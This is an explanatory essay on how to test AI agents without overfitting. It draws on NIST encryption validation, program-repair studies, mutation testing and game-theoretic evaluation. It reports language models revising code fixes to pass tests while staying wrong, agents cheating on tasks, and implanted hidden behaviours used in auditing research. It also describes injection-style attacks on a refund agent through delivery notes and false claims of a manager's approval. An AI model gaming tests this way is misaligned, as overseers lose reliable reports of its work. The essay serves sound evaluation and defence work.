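The refund shop's closest equivalent to a road test is comparing its test results with a sample of real conversations. This check is weaker than the one for cars because the shop's judge may make more mistakes on messy real conversations than on tidy generated ones, whereas an exhaust instrument measures the same gas on the road and in the laboratory. The shop must also handle customers who deliberately attempt fraud, while drivers don't normally try to make their cars pollute. If one customer in 5,000 attempts fraud, a sample of 1,000 conversations has an 82% chance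 of containing no attempts, so the shop would still need artificial attacks.

### Encryption devices and the 1977 test

The designers of the US government's encryption tests anticipated cheating from the start. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES uses a secret key to scramble a block of data, and a company that wanted to sell a DES device to a federal agency needed a certificate that the device did this correctly. *Validating the Correctness of Hardware Implementations of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (Gait, 1977) explains how the Bureau tested these devices.

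The first part of the test was a fixed set of 291 cases, each with a key, an input and a known answer. The Bureau chose them to exercise every basic element of the method. For example, DES uses eight substitution tables with 64 entries each, and 19 of the cases together used every entry at least once. The Bureau found those 19 by trying nearly 200 random sets. The fixed test took less than five minutes.

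The Bureau published all 291 cases with their answers, so a dishonest manufacturer could have built a device that stored the answers and did nothing else. Because "the test set is known to all", Gait writes, the Bureau added tests on pseudorandom data, which look random but come from a repeatable calculation. An operator chose a starting key and input. The device then performed four million tests, each consisting of two encryptions and a decryption, alongside a unit the Bureau had built. Each test's output became the next test's input, and the key changed every 10,000 tests. The run could take eight hours and stopped at the first disagreement between the two units. A device that stored only the 291 published answers would almost certainly have failed within the first few operations.

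The certificate recorded the starting and final values, so anybody with a correct device could repeat the run. The manufacturer couldn't predict the test but could check it afterwards. This would be useful for AI too. A vendor could keep its test cases secret until a deployer had submitted its agent, then publish them with the results, as long as it never reused the cases.

The Bureau was also careful not to overstate what a pass meant. It tested one device from the production line and left the quality of the others to the manufacturer. It printed on the certificate, where buyers would see it, that it had done no reliability test and gave no warranty.

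### How NIST tests encryption software today

NIST's tests still follow much of this design. A vendor declares what its software can do, such as the message lengths it accepts. A NIST server generates test inputs to match, the vendor's software processes them, and the server checks the answers. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*, the software itself never goes to NIST.

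Anyone can practise on a free demonstration server, but only accredited laboratories can use the certification server. Requiring a laboratory presumably also makes it harder for a vendor to cheat by using someone else's software to answer NIST's inputs.

Unlimited practice does little harm here, though it would undermine most AI safety suites. The official test uses new inputs, and there are far too many possible inputs to memorise. The easiest way to get all the answers right is to do the calculation correctly, at least for the kinds of input the server sends.

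### Messages too long for the test

NIST's server tested hash functions only with messages of up to 65,535 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, which other software uses to check, for example, that nobody has altered a file. Mouha and Celi (2020), in *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, showed that these tests had missed a flaw in CoreCrypto, the encryption library in Apple's iPhones, iPads and Macs.

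Eleven of CoreCrypto's 12 hash functions went into an infinite loop when given a message of 4 gibibytes (about 4.3 billion bytes) or more. The software processed a message in chunks, subtracting each chunk's length from the amount left to process. For messages this long, a coding error discarded part of the chunk's length, so the amount left never reached zero. An attacker could exploit this by sending a huge file with a digital signature, even an invalid one, because the software would hang while checking it.

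Every version of CoreCrypto that held a valid government certificate at the time had this fault. Triggering it takes a message about 520,000 times as long as the longest one in NIST's tests, so billions more random tests within NIST's length limit would not have found it. The same limit applied to tests of every other vendor's software, so they would also have missed any fault that only longer messages trigger.

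Random inputs protect against a manufacturer memorising the test, but only within the range the test's designers chose. An evaluation generator's taxonomy limits its tests in the same way.

Mouha and Celi, who both worked at NIST, proposed a Large Data Test, and NIST adopted it. Sending several gibibytes to every vendor would be impractical, so the server sends a short pattern and an instruction to repeat it until the message reaches a given length.

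The large test is still optional under *ACVP SHA3 and SHAKE JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026), the current rules for testing one family of hash functions. The ordinary limit remains 65,536 bits, and vendors can specially request tests at lengths of 1, 2, 4 or 8 gibibytes. A vendor that chose only 1 and 2 gibibytes would still pass with a fault like CoreCrypto's, so users would have to check which lengths the certificate covered.

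### A flaw that spread through reused code

The same researchers later found a more serious flaw that the new test would also have missed. It was in software published by the designers of SHA-3, a standard hash function that NIST chose through a public competition. The programming languages Python and PHP both adopted that code. Mouha and Celi (2023), in *A Vulnerability in Implementations of SHA-3, SHAKE, EdDSA, and Other NIST-Approved Algorithms*, traced the flaw to January 2011, more than 11 years before they reported it.

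The flaw appears only when a long message arrives in pieces. Suppose a program sends one byte, followed by 4,294,967,295 more. The total is 4,294,967,296, one more than the largest number the software could store. The sum wraps around to zero, like a car's odometer, so the data passes the software's check that it will fit in a small area of memory. The software then writes past the end of that area, replacing whatever is there. Mouha and Celi built a file that, when hashed, let an attacker run any program on the victim's computer.

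The Large Data Test doesn't detect this, because it sends the long message in a single piece. Mouha and Celi proposed another test that splits the message. Their test isn't among the four types in NIST's April 2026 specification, though vendors can run it themselves.

OpenSSL, another widely used encryption library, had its own SHA-3 code without the flaw, so Python's developers could switch to that code. Having a second, independently written program made the repair easier, although it did not prevent the flaw. Variety has the same benefit when deployers use different models.

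Despite these bugs, Mouha and Celi consider NIST's tests highly effective at finding many types of error. Vendors also can't easily fix a failure by memorising answers. But NIST added the large test only after researchers had found the fault by other means. AI test vendors will probably also learn from outsiders about many attacks their tests miss, so they need a way to receive these reports and quickly turn them into tests.

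### What changes without one right answer

Encryption is unusually easy to test because every input has one right answer. NIST can generate a new test, work out the answer with its own software and compare it with the vendor's, without human judgement. A safety policy seldom gives one right answer for every case. If a customer asks for a $60 refund on a kettle and sends a blurry photo, two sensible managers might disagree about whether to pay, just as the people who checked ASSERT's judges sometimes disagreed.

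Some of the refund agent's rules do have definite answers. For example, it must never pay more than $100 without a human's approval, whatever the customer writes. The shop could test this without an AI judge by generating 10,000 requests for random amounts, having the agent handle them in a copy of the payment system, and counting the payments over the limit. This is close to NIST's method, and deployers should use it wherever they can write a rule in a form a computer can check. RAMPART's checks on which tools an agent used are a step toward this.

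The shop must still choose a range of tests. Testing random amounts would reveal an agent that pays $101, but might miss one that pays the same customer $90 five times, unless the test also varied the number of requests. The test might also miss the wording that persuades the agent to break its rule.

Another difference is that NIST can demand perfection. A correct encryption program should get all four million answers right, so NIST can reject any program that makes one error. Few deployers of AI agents could insist on zero failures. They need to choose an acceptable failure rate, and a given rate means little unless the tests are equally hard each time. NIST doesn't have this problem, because a correct program passes however hard the inputs are.

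Outsiders can sometimes learn things by inspecting an AI system that they can't learn by testing it. An inspector who read eClinicalWorks' code could have seen the 16 typed-in codes, and an inspector who read the refund agent's instructions could see 20 rules about named customers. But if a developer has trained the same narrow behaviour into a model, it is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. Tests on fresh cases are therefore more important for such a model.

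### What EU law requires of high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires conformity assessment for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and marking exams, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. The refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk. If the shop built an agent to screen job applicants, the shop would normally count as the system's "provider" and would have to do the assessment, even if it built the agent on another company's model.

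The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates, under which providers did not yet have to complete these assessments at the end of 2026.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Agreed date |
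|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider if it fully applies the official standards, otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | Whoever assesses the product under those rules, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

For most of the listed uses, the AI Act relies on self-declaration. The provider checks its own system and documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Unlike NIST's rules for encryption, the Act does not require a sample of unseen tests from an independent laboratory.

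Standards determine what the provider checks. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A pass from Promptfoo or ASSERT does not create this "presumption of conformity", although a provider could include the result in its evidence.

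The Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A company therefore can't run a hiring agent through its tests and then decide that a 7% failure rate is good enough. But the company could still repair the agent until it met a 1% threshold on the same tests. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation of the system. This arguably rules out tests that have already guided repairs, but regulators and courts haven't settled how strictly to read the definition.

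After selling a system, providers must monitor how it performs and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. The system needs a new assessment after any substantial modification, which could well include replacing the underlying model. This approach resembles Europe's treatment of cars more than NIST's treatment of encryption, though the provider does most of the monitoring.

Providers must also keep technical documentation that authorities can demand, including test logs and dated, signed test reports. This would give a regulator much more information than an insurer gets from a "yes" on a form. But the Act does not specifically require the documentation to record how many times the team used the tests to guide repairs, so a provider could submit a signed report of a run with no failures and omit that number.

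## How software testing handles fixed test suites

Software engineers have measured what happens when someone repairs a program until it passes a fixed set of tests. Their experiments use one suite to guide the repairs and an independent suite to evaluate them. The shop needs the same comparison to learn how good its own repairs are.

### Repairing programs until the tests pass

Automated repair tools take a program that fails some of its tests and edit it until it passes them all. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) tried two of these tools on 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for an introductory course. GenProg repeatedly changes and recombines the versions that pass the most tests, and TrpAutoRepair tries random single edits.

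Each program had two suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements. Software generated most of the other, choosing inputs to exercise every branch of a correct solution. When the tools used the instructor's tests to guide repairs, each tool got nearly 60% of the programs to pass all of those tests. But the median repaired program passed only 75% of the generated tests. If a program had already passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were about as likely to break something as to fix something.

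In one assignment, students had to write a program that returns the middle of three numbers. One student's program failed when the second number was the smallest and the third was the middle one, as in 2, 0, 1. GenProg, an automated repair tool, used six generated tests to guide its repair. It added a rule to return the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. That is right for 2, 0, 1, the only generated test that met this condition, but for 6, 2, 8 it gives 8 instead of 6. The repaired program passed all six generated tests but only five of the instructor's seven, one fewer than before the repair.

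The repair tools produced better patches when they had more tests. Their patches passed fewer held-out tests when the tools had only a quarter or half of the instructor's suite.

The students overfitted too. They could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and after each submission they learned only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed. Their programs did not do statistically significantly better on the generated tests than the tools' programs. Experienced programmers might do better, but hiding which tests failed doesn't prevent overfitting.

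Motwani, Soto and colleagues (2020), in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, repeated the experiment with four tools and faults from five large Java projects. Depending on the tool, between 13.8% and 46.1% of the patches passed every independent test. On average, the patches passed about 96% of those tests, which is less than the 98.3% that the faulty programs had passed before repair. Even when the researchers counted only each tool's best patch for each fault, 28.5% of the patches broke more tests than they fixed.

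Held-out tests can also miss bad repairs. In *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Godio and colleagues (2025) returned to the student programs, using software that searches for inputs on which a program breaks its formal specification. They found faults in patches that had passed held-out tests. Larger suites of about 100 or 1,000 tests reduced overfitting, but mostly by rejecting bad patches, and they produced few new correct ones. The shop can likewise expect a bigger suite to block some bad repairs but to be little help in making good ones.

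### Language models that repair code

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in language models. SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests that check each fix. The researchers gave 449 of these bug reports to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each one, the model wrote a fix and, separately, a test based on the report. If the fix failed that test, the model could revise the fix or the test up to 15 times.

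| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes that passed the model's own test at first | 229 | 176 |
| Share of those that were wrong | 21.8% | 33.0% |
| Share wrong after adding the revised fixes that passed | 25.5% | 35.9% |
| Revised fixes that passed when the model saw the test | 22, of which 14 were wrong | 22, of which 13 were wrong |
| Revised fixes that passed when it saw only pass or fail | 14, of which 8 were wrong | 16, of which 11 were wrong |

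Revision increased the number of passes more than the number of correct fixes. Claude's revisions produced 22 more passes, but only eight of those fixes were right. One of the eight had already been right before the revision, and two other fixes that had been right became wrong, so the net gain was five problems out of 449. Hiding the test reduced the number of passes but had no clear effect on the share that were wrong. These models are old, and current ones probably write better fixes, but they may also be better at finding ways to satisfy a test.

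One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its administration pages displayed some stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON, a standard data format. The model wrote a fix and a test from the bug report. When the fix failed the test, the model revised it until it passed, but it then failed other cases in the hidden test. Code in the example tries to convert the data to JSON and, if it can't, returns the placeholder for an empty field. An administrator would then see an empty field where there was data, and a test that used only convertible data would not reveal the error.

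### Why test suites wear out

Beizer (1990), in *Software Testing Techniques*, called a related problem the pesticide paradox: every method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that it can't find. Suppose the refund agent has 50 faults and the shop's suite can detect 30 of them, or 60%. After the shop fixes those 30, the suite can detect none of the remaining 20, however often the shop runs it.

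Beizer gives another reason why "test suites wear out". Programmers learn from the bugs a suite finds and stop making those mistakes, so a suite that gives good feedback becomes less effective sooner. The software improves, but the suite becomes worse at revealing its remaining bugs. Something similar could happen to a popular AI suite if model developers train their next models to resist its attacks.

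The pesticide metaphor suits the refund agent better than it suits ordinary software. Ordinary bugs don't adapt to tests, but people attempting fraud will look for whatever still works, much as insects evolve resistance to pesticides.

Beizer recommends keeping statistics on the types of bugs found, so that a team can tell how much effectiveness its suite has lost. The shop could record every incident with a real customer and check whether its suite had a test that should have caught it. If the suite would have caught eight of ten incidents in spring but only one of ten in autumn, the shop needs new tests.

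### Code coverage as a target

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. Many teams set a target for it, such as 80%. But a test can run a line of code without checking what the line does. Suppose the refund agent's payment code has one branch for amounts up to $100 and another for larger amounts. Two tests, one for $60 and one for $400, cover both branches. If they check only for a polite reply, they will pass even when the agent wrongly pays the $400.

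In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes compared the coverage of test suites for Java programs with the number of planted faults the suites caught. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and catch more faults, so the researchers compared suites of the same size. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that the remaining relationship was weak or moderate, depending on the measure of effectiveness. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) quotes their conclusion: "High levels of coverage do not indicate that a test suite is effective."

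Suites written by language models show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), nearly all the suites had coverage close to 100%, but the share of planted faults they caught varied widely. The correlation between the two was only 0.11, partly because coverage varied so little. Suites with more tests tended to catch slightly fewer faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* also found a weak relationship across individual suites, but a stronger one across model averages. Coverage may therefore help in choosing a model to write tests, but it is a weak guide to the quality of any one suite.

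The evidence from program repair is mixed on whether higher test coverage leads to better patches. Smith and colleagues found that it did, but they used the number of tests as a stand-in for coverage. Motwani and colleagues measured the two separately and found that more tests helped very slightly, while higher coverage was associated with slightly worse patches for three of the four tools.

Low coverage is still a useful warning, because tests can't find a fault in code they never run. An evaluation generator's list of categories is similarly useful. The shop can use it to find a gap, such as a missing category for delivery notes, but not to tell whether the tests in a category are hard enough to catch anything.

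### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing is a more direct way to measure a suite. An engineer takes a program that passes its tests, introduces one small fault, such as replacing "more than" with "less than", and runs the suite again. If a test fails, the suite has caught the fault. The engineer then restores the program and repeats the process with hundreds of other faults. The share of faults the suite catches is its mutation score.

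The engineer then examines each change the suite missed. Some don't affect how the program behaves, so they don't count against the suite. The rest reveal gaps that call for new tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applies this method to SWE-bench. A language model writes subtly wrong versions of a correct fix that still pass the benchmark's tests, and these versions show where the tests need strengthening.

The shop could do this by making six copies of its refund agent, planting one fault in each, and running its usual suite with a judge that reads only the chat.

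| Planted fault | Relevant test in the suite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limit raised from $100 to $1,000 | Customer says a manager approved $400 | Caught |
| Instruction to distrust claims of approval deleted | Customer says a manager approved $400 | Caught |
| Agent refuses every refund over $50 | Customer asks for $60 for a broken kettle | Caught |
| Agent obeys instructions in delivery notes | None | Missed |
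| Check for earlier refunds on the same order deleted | None | Missed |
| Agent refuses in the chat but pays anyway | Customer says a manager approved $400 | Missed |

The mutation score is 3/6, or 50%. The delivery notes and the repeated refunds need new tests. The suite already has the right test for the agent that refuses but pays, but that test needs a new judge that checks whether money left the account.

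AI agents complicate this method because their behaviour varies between runs. If a planted fault makes the agent fail the relevant test 30% of the time, one run will probably miss it, while ten runs have a 97% chance of catching it at least once. The unaltered agent may also fail sometimes, so the shop has to run both versions several times and compare them. *AgentAssay* (2026), which defines types of planted fault for AI agents, adds that a good suite should tolerate harmless changes, such as replacing a word in the instructions with a synonym.

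A mutation score can become a target too. If the shop writes one test for each planted fault it missed, its score will rise to 100%, but that is little evidence that the tests catch other faults. A colleague who hasn't seen the new tests should then plant different faults.

### Planted faults in AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply mutation testing to AI agents, including some of their safety rules. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted 1,084 faults in ten systems, each combining several AI agents. One system handles customer service for an airline, where one agent answers questions and another changes seats. A planted fault might let the question-answering agent change seats as well. Most customers wouldn't notice, so a suite that checks only whether customers get what they asked for could easily miss the fault.

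The researchers compared three suites that imitate common testing practice. Of the 177 faults that could lead an agent to use a forbidden tool, the best of the three caught 55.9%. A much larger suite, with a test for every permission and prohibition, caught them all, but this was guaranteed because the researchers counted only faults that those tests could reveal. The 55.9% figure is more informative, though it describes an imitation of developers' tests rather than a suite that anyone sells. All the agents also ran on one small model, GPT-4.1 mini.

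Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, tested a generated suite more directly by planting seven faults in an airline agent. Yadav counted a fault as caught if the suite's pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. A generated suite of 90 scenarios caught one fault, an instruction to hand every customer to a human, while 50 tests written by people caught none.

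The overall pass rate did not show faults that individual tests had revealed. When Yadav removed the agent's tool for cancelling bookings, the agent failed all three handwritten tests that needed the tool and that it had passed before. But its overall score rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because its results on unrelated tests happened to improve. Even without that improvement, three failures in 50 tests could lower the score by only six percentage points. On the 12 generated scenarios about cancellation, the pass rate fell by 67 percentage points. The shop should therefore look at the results for each rule separately. If four of its 200 tests cover delivery notes, an agent that fails all four can still score 98%.

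Yadav also deleted a rule about cancelling within 24 hours, and the generated suite had no scenario for that rule. The shop could find such a gap without planting faults, by checking that each rule in its policy has a test. This was a small pilot with one fault of each type and one run of each scenario, so the count of one in seven is a rough guide at best.

Rehan (2026) got much better results in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*. AI-written tests for four agents caught 86–100% of planted faults, including skipped identity checks and leaks of personal data. But an AI model wrote the tests from specification files that also listed the faults to plant, which may have made those faults easier to catch.

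In alignment research, *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours, so that others can measure how well auditing tools find them. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. A high score on planted faults, such as the ten quirks in Anthropic's check of Bloom, may therefore partly reflect how easy those faults were to find.

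Nobody seems to have published a mutation score for garak, Promptfoo or ASSERT. Such a score would be useful to buyers because it measures what a suite can detect rather than how many tests it contains.

### Regression tests and release tests

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues distinguish testing to find and remove defects from testing to assess how reliable a program already is. A deployer needs both, but a fixed suite is much better suited to finding and removing defects.

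A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work or brought back an old fault. The shop's team can read these tests and rerun them as often as it likes. If the agent once paid $400 to a customer who mentioned a manager, the shop should repeat that test after every change to see whether that failure has returned. When Ahmed and colleagues showed models the hidden tests for a bug, 5.8% of Claude's fixes and 11.3% of GPT-4o's passed those tests but broke something else, which the project's older tests caught.

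A release test estimates how a finished version will behave on requests it hasn't seen, so developers have to keep the test out of the development process. Similarly, nostalgebraist wanted to run some evaluations only on the final checkpoint.

In Rehan's experiment, an AI model revised each agent's instructions until the agent passed a set of visible tests, and Rehan then ran hidden ones. Agents that passed every visible test also passed 97% of the hidden tests on average. Rehan then changed the agents' specifications and had the model revise the instructions again. Regression tests showed that the agents that passed every new visible test still did 97% of what they were supposed to keep doing from the old version. But these agents passed only 78% of the new hidden tests, a drop that the regression tests did not detect.

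A release test can become a regression test, but not the reverse. If the agent fails six of 200 release tests, the shop should add those six to its regression suite, repair the agent, and write new release tests for the next version. For agents in production, Rehan similarly recommends adding failed hidden tests to the visible set.

The shop can therefore use a vendor's fixed suite for regression testing indefinitely. It could also use the suite once as a release test, but only if the agent's team has never seen it and the underlying model's developer hasn't trained on it. A deployer usually can't check whether the developer has. An evaluation generator is somewhat more useful because it can write a new batch of tests for each release. But regenerated tests tend to have the same gaps as the old ones, so the shop's release tests should include some from another source, such as its own records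 of attempted fraud.

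## Test designs that keep a shared suite informative

The shop can keep its release tests away from the people who repair its agent. A vendor with 1,000 customers has a harder job, because every customer that runs the suite can learn something about it and adjust its agent to match. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to analyze how much the owner of a test should reveal to people who are trying to raise their scores.

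### A game between an evaluator and a developer

In the game, an evaluator chooses the tasks and a developer builds an AI model to get the highest published score. The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society, weighted by how much each matters. Neither side knows of all these tasks, and the developer may know of some that the evaluator doesn't, perhaps from its own private safety tests.

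A score in this game measures how well the model does a task, so memorising answers doesn't affect it. But the developer can still neglect any task it doesn't expect in the test. The game is therefore more relevant to shared blind spots than to narrow repairs like the instruction about Dana's kettle.

If an evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, two models that do equally well on them get the same score, even if one does very badly at everything else. The developer therefore gains nothing by working on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that if the set leaves anything out, the developer may build the wrong model. They take a model that doesn't get the top score and suppose that it beats the top scorer at a missing task by enough to outweigh all the published tasks. This shows that a fixed set can fail, but not that it usually fails badly. The loss may be small if work on the published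 tasks also improves the model at the missing ones.

Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list secret, draws one task from it at random and scores the model on that task alone. The developer's best strategy is to prepare for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks the task is to come up. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B × TV.

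B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of weight that would have to move between tasks to make the developer's beliefs about the test match the tasks' true importance.

For example, suppose ten types of attack matter equally and the evaluator can test for only six of them. If the developer thinks all ten are equally likely to come up, TV is zero and the developer works on all ten. If it thinks the other four are half as likely as the six, TV is 0.15 and the limit on the loss is 0.6B. If it correctly guesses that only the six can come up, TV is 0.4 and it ignores the other four, as it would if the evaluator had published its list. The formula then gives a limit of 1.6B, which isn't useful because the loss can never exceed B.

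Drawing tasks at random gives a developer a reason to work on tasks the evaluator doesn't have only if the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. Truong and colleagues consider this plausible for well-informed developers, though they concede that beliefs can't always be measured. It is much less plausible for a deployer that uses an open-source scanner such as garak, because the deployer can read the scanner's list of attack types. Hiding the individual prompts would not make the deployer worry about a type that isn't on the list.

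### How repeated tests give the secret away

A score based on one task is very noisy, so a real evaluator would draw several tasks each round. The developer sees them and updates its beliefs. For this case, Truong and colleagues show that the loss is at most

4B·m/(m + |F|),

where m is the number of tasks the developer has seen so far and |F| is the number of tasks that matter, including those the evaluator doesn't know about. The fraction m/(m + |F|) is the weight the developer gives to what it has seen, as opposed to what it believed at the start.

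With 1,000 tasks and 20 revealed per round, the developer has seen 200 after ten rounds. The fraction is then 200/1,200, or one sixth, and the limit is 0.67B. In the seventeenth round, m passes a third of |F|, and the limit exceeds B and is no longer informative. The same argument works with a constant of 2 instead of 4, but even then the limit would be useless once m passed |F|.

The formula assumes the developer starts with correct beliefs about what matters and learns about each task separately. A real developer would probably generalise from one task to another and learn faster. For example, if a tenth of the important tasks involve delivery notes and the evaluator tests them in proportion, the chance of seeing none in 60 draws is only about 0.2%. A developer that had seen none after three rounds could be fairly sure the evaluator had no such tests.

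Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep correcting its list. In each round, it finds a gap and moves a share ρ of its testing to tasks near that gap. Bigger gaps are more likely to be found. The part of the loss that comes from the evaluator's original bias is multiplied by 1 − ρ each round, so if ρ is 0.1, about 12% of that part remains after 20 rounds. They suggest using users' incident reports and audits of test coverage to find gaps, and checking whether the ranking of models depends on which tests the evaluator picks.

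One simulation, based on the multiple-choice knowledge and reasoning test MMLU-Pro, compared publishing test tasks with drawing them at random. It used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question depended on eight underlying skills. A simulated developer had to divide a fixed amount of effort among those skills, and a simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks, out of 400, that needed none of four hidden skills. When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the hidden skills, however many tasks it published. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best result for society.

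The simulation also covered 200 rounds of repeated testing, with 1 to 64 tasks revealed per round and ρ from 0 to 0.2. The total loss ranged from under 0.1 to about 8, and was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected slowly. A total of 8 is about 0.04 per round, in a simulation where scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks are in this worst case by default, because they publish everything and rarely change. HELM, a collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

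The paper also derives a formula for how many tasks to reveal per round, which balances noise against leakage, but it doesn't seem precise enough to rely on. With ρ at 0.01, the formula gave about 10 tasks, but the best number in the simulation was 3. With ρ at 0.1, it gave about 12, and the best was 34, though many other numbers did almost as well.

### One developer and a thousand deployers

The game is about capability benchmarks, so the importance of each task stays fixed. In safety, attackers look for whatever a popular suite neglects, which makes the missing tasks more important. The loss from a gap could therefore be larger than the game implies.

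The game also has only one developer. Suppose instead that a vendor has 1,000 hidden tests and draws a different 20 for each deployer. Fifty deployers who compared notes after one round would have seen about 640 of the 1,000 (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%). Even five would bring the formula's limit close much sooner:

| Rounds | Tasks seen by one deployer | Limit on the loss | Tasks seen by five who pool | Limit on the loss |
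|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.08B | 100 | 0.36B |
| 3 | 60 | 0.23B | 300 | 0.92B |
| 4 | 80 | 0.30B | 400 | None |
| 10 | 200 | 0.67B | 1,000 | None |

The vendor could slow the exposure of its tests by giving every deployer the same 20 in each round. Deployers would then learn nothing extra by pooling their tests, but one that ran the suite late in the round could get the tests from one that ran it early. Pooling can also happen without dishonesty. A consultant who repairs agents for thirty shops will do it automatically, and so will deployers who warn each other about new attacks, a practice that is otherwise good for safety.

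### Private tests

The simplest way to keep tests unseen is not to publish them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. But it publishes the scores in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models in early December 2026. In its tests of whether agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

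Anthropic notes that benchmark answers leak through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, and keeping a test private also makes such leaks harder. But the vendor still has to send the prompts to the system being tested. The company that runs the model can log them, and the deployer's own logs will usually contain them too. A vendor could ask for a copy of the agent and run it on its own servers, but that is awkward for an agent connected to a payment system. Otherwise, the vendor has to trust its customers or treat each test as used up after one run.

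Replacing used tests is expensive. Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions and has paid more than $1 million in prizes across 19 of them since September 2024. The latest competition offers $300,000, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Much of the effort goes into attacks that fail. For one group of 26 models, the tracker lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, only 1,179 of whom broke any model. The winners also know their own attacks, so these tests are never completely secret.

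### A practice set beside a hidden one

A vendor can publish one set of tests for practice and keep another for the official score. The industry consortium MLCommons does this with its safety benchmark, AILuminate (Mattson, Liang, Vanschoren et al., 2025). Developers can study the practice prompts, but MLCommons calculates the official score on hidden prompts.

A vendor can supply a practice set of prompts alongside the official one. If the two sets are equally hard, the difference between a system's scores on them estimates how much its developer has fitted it to the practice prompts. A system that fails 1% of the practice set and 6% of the official one has probably learned the practice prompts better than the behaviour they test. The vendor has to write and maintain both sets, and it has to divide the prompts between them at random, or the difference will partly reflect difficulty.

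Developers can also learn from the practice set which kinds of harm the official test covers. That is fair to them, but it removes the uncertainty that random drawing relies on in Truong and colleagues' game. The hidden prompts could also leak. The paper's co-authors include people at NVIDIA, Meta and Google DeepMind, which all develop models, so MLCommons has to control carefully who sees the prompts, though there is no evidence here that any have leaked.

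### New tests for every run

An evaluation generator can write a new suite for each run, so there is no fixed set to leak. Bloom does this by default, and NIST's server does the same for tests of encryption software. LiveBench, a general benchmark that Truong and colleagues cite, gets a similar benefit by replacing its tasks every month with new ones based on recent information.

Generating new tests costs little beyond the computing, but they tend to have the same gaps as the generator's earlier ones. Truong and colleagues distinguish benchmarks that only replace their questions from those that also change what they cover. Only a change in coverage can correct a blind spot, but it also makes scores hard to compare from one year to the next.

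### Fewer scores

A vendor can also limit what each run reveals. In *The Ladder*, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt propose a leaderboard that releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin.

Suppose the step is five percentage points and the refund agent's first version fails 10% of the hidden tests. The vendor reports 10%. The second version fails 8%, an improvement smaller than the step, so the vendor reports 10% again. The third fails 4%, which the vendor rounds to the nearest step and reports as 5%. The team never sees small changes in the score, which are mostly luck, so it can't use them to tune the agent.

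The Ladder leaderboard works because it can report only a limited number of improvements to each entrant. With a five-point step, the limit is about 20, whether the entrant submits 50 versions or 5,000. The worst-case error therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, instead of its square root as on an ordinary leaderboard. When Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds in an experiment, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder developed only a small bias. They also replayed real entries to a Kaggle photo contest, and the Ladder's results were very close to the official ones.

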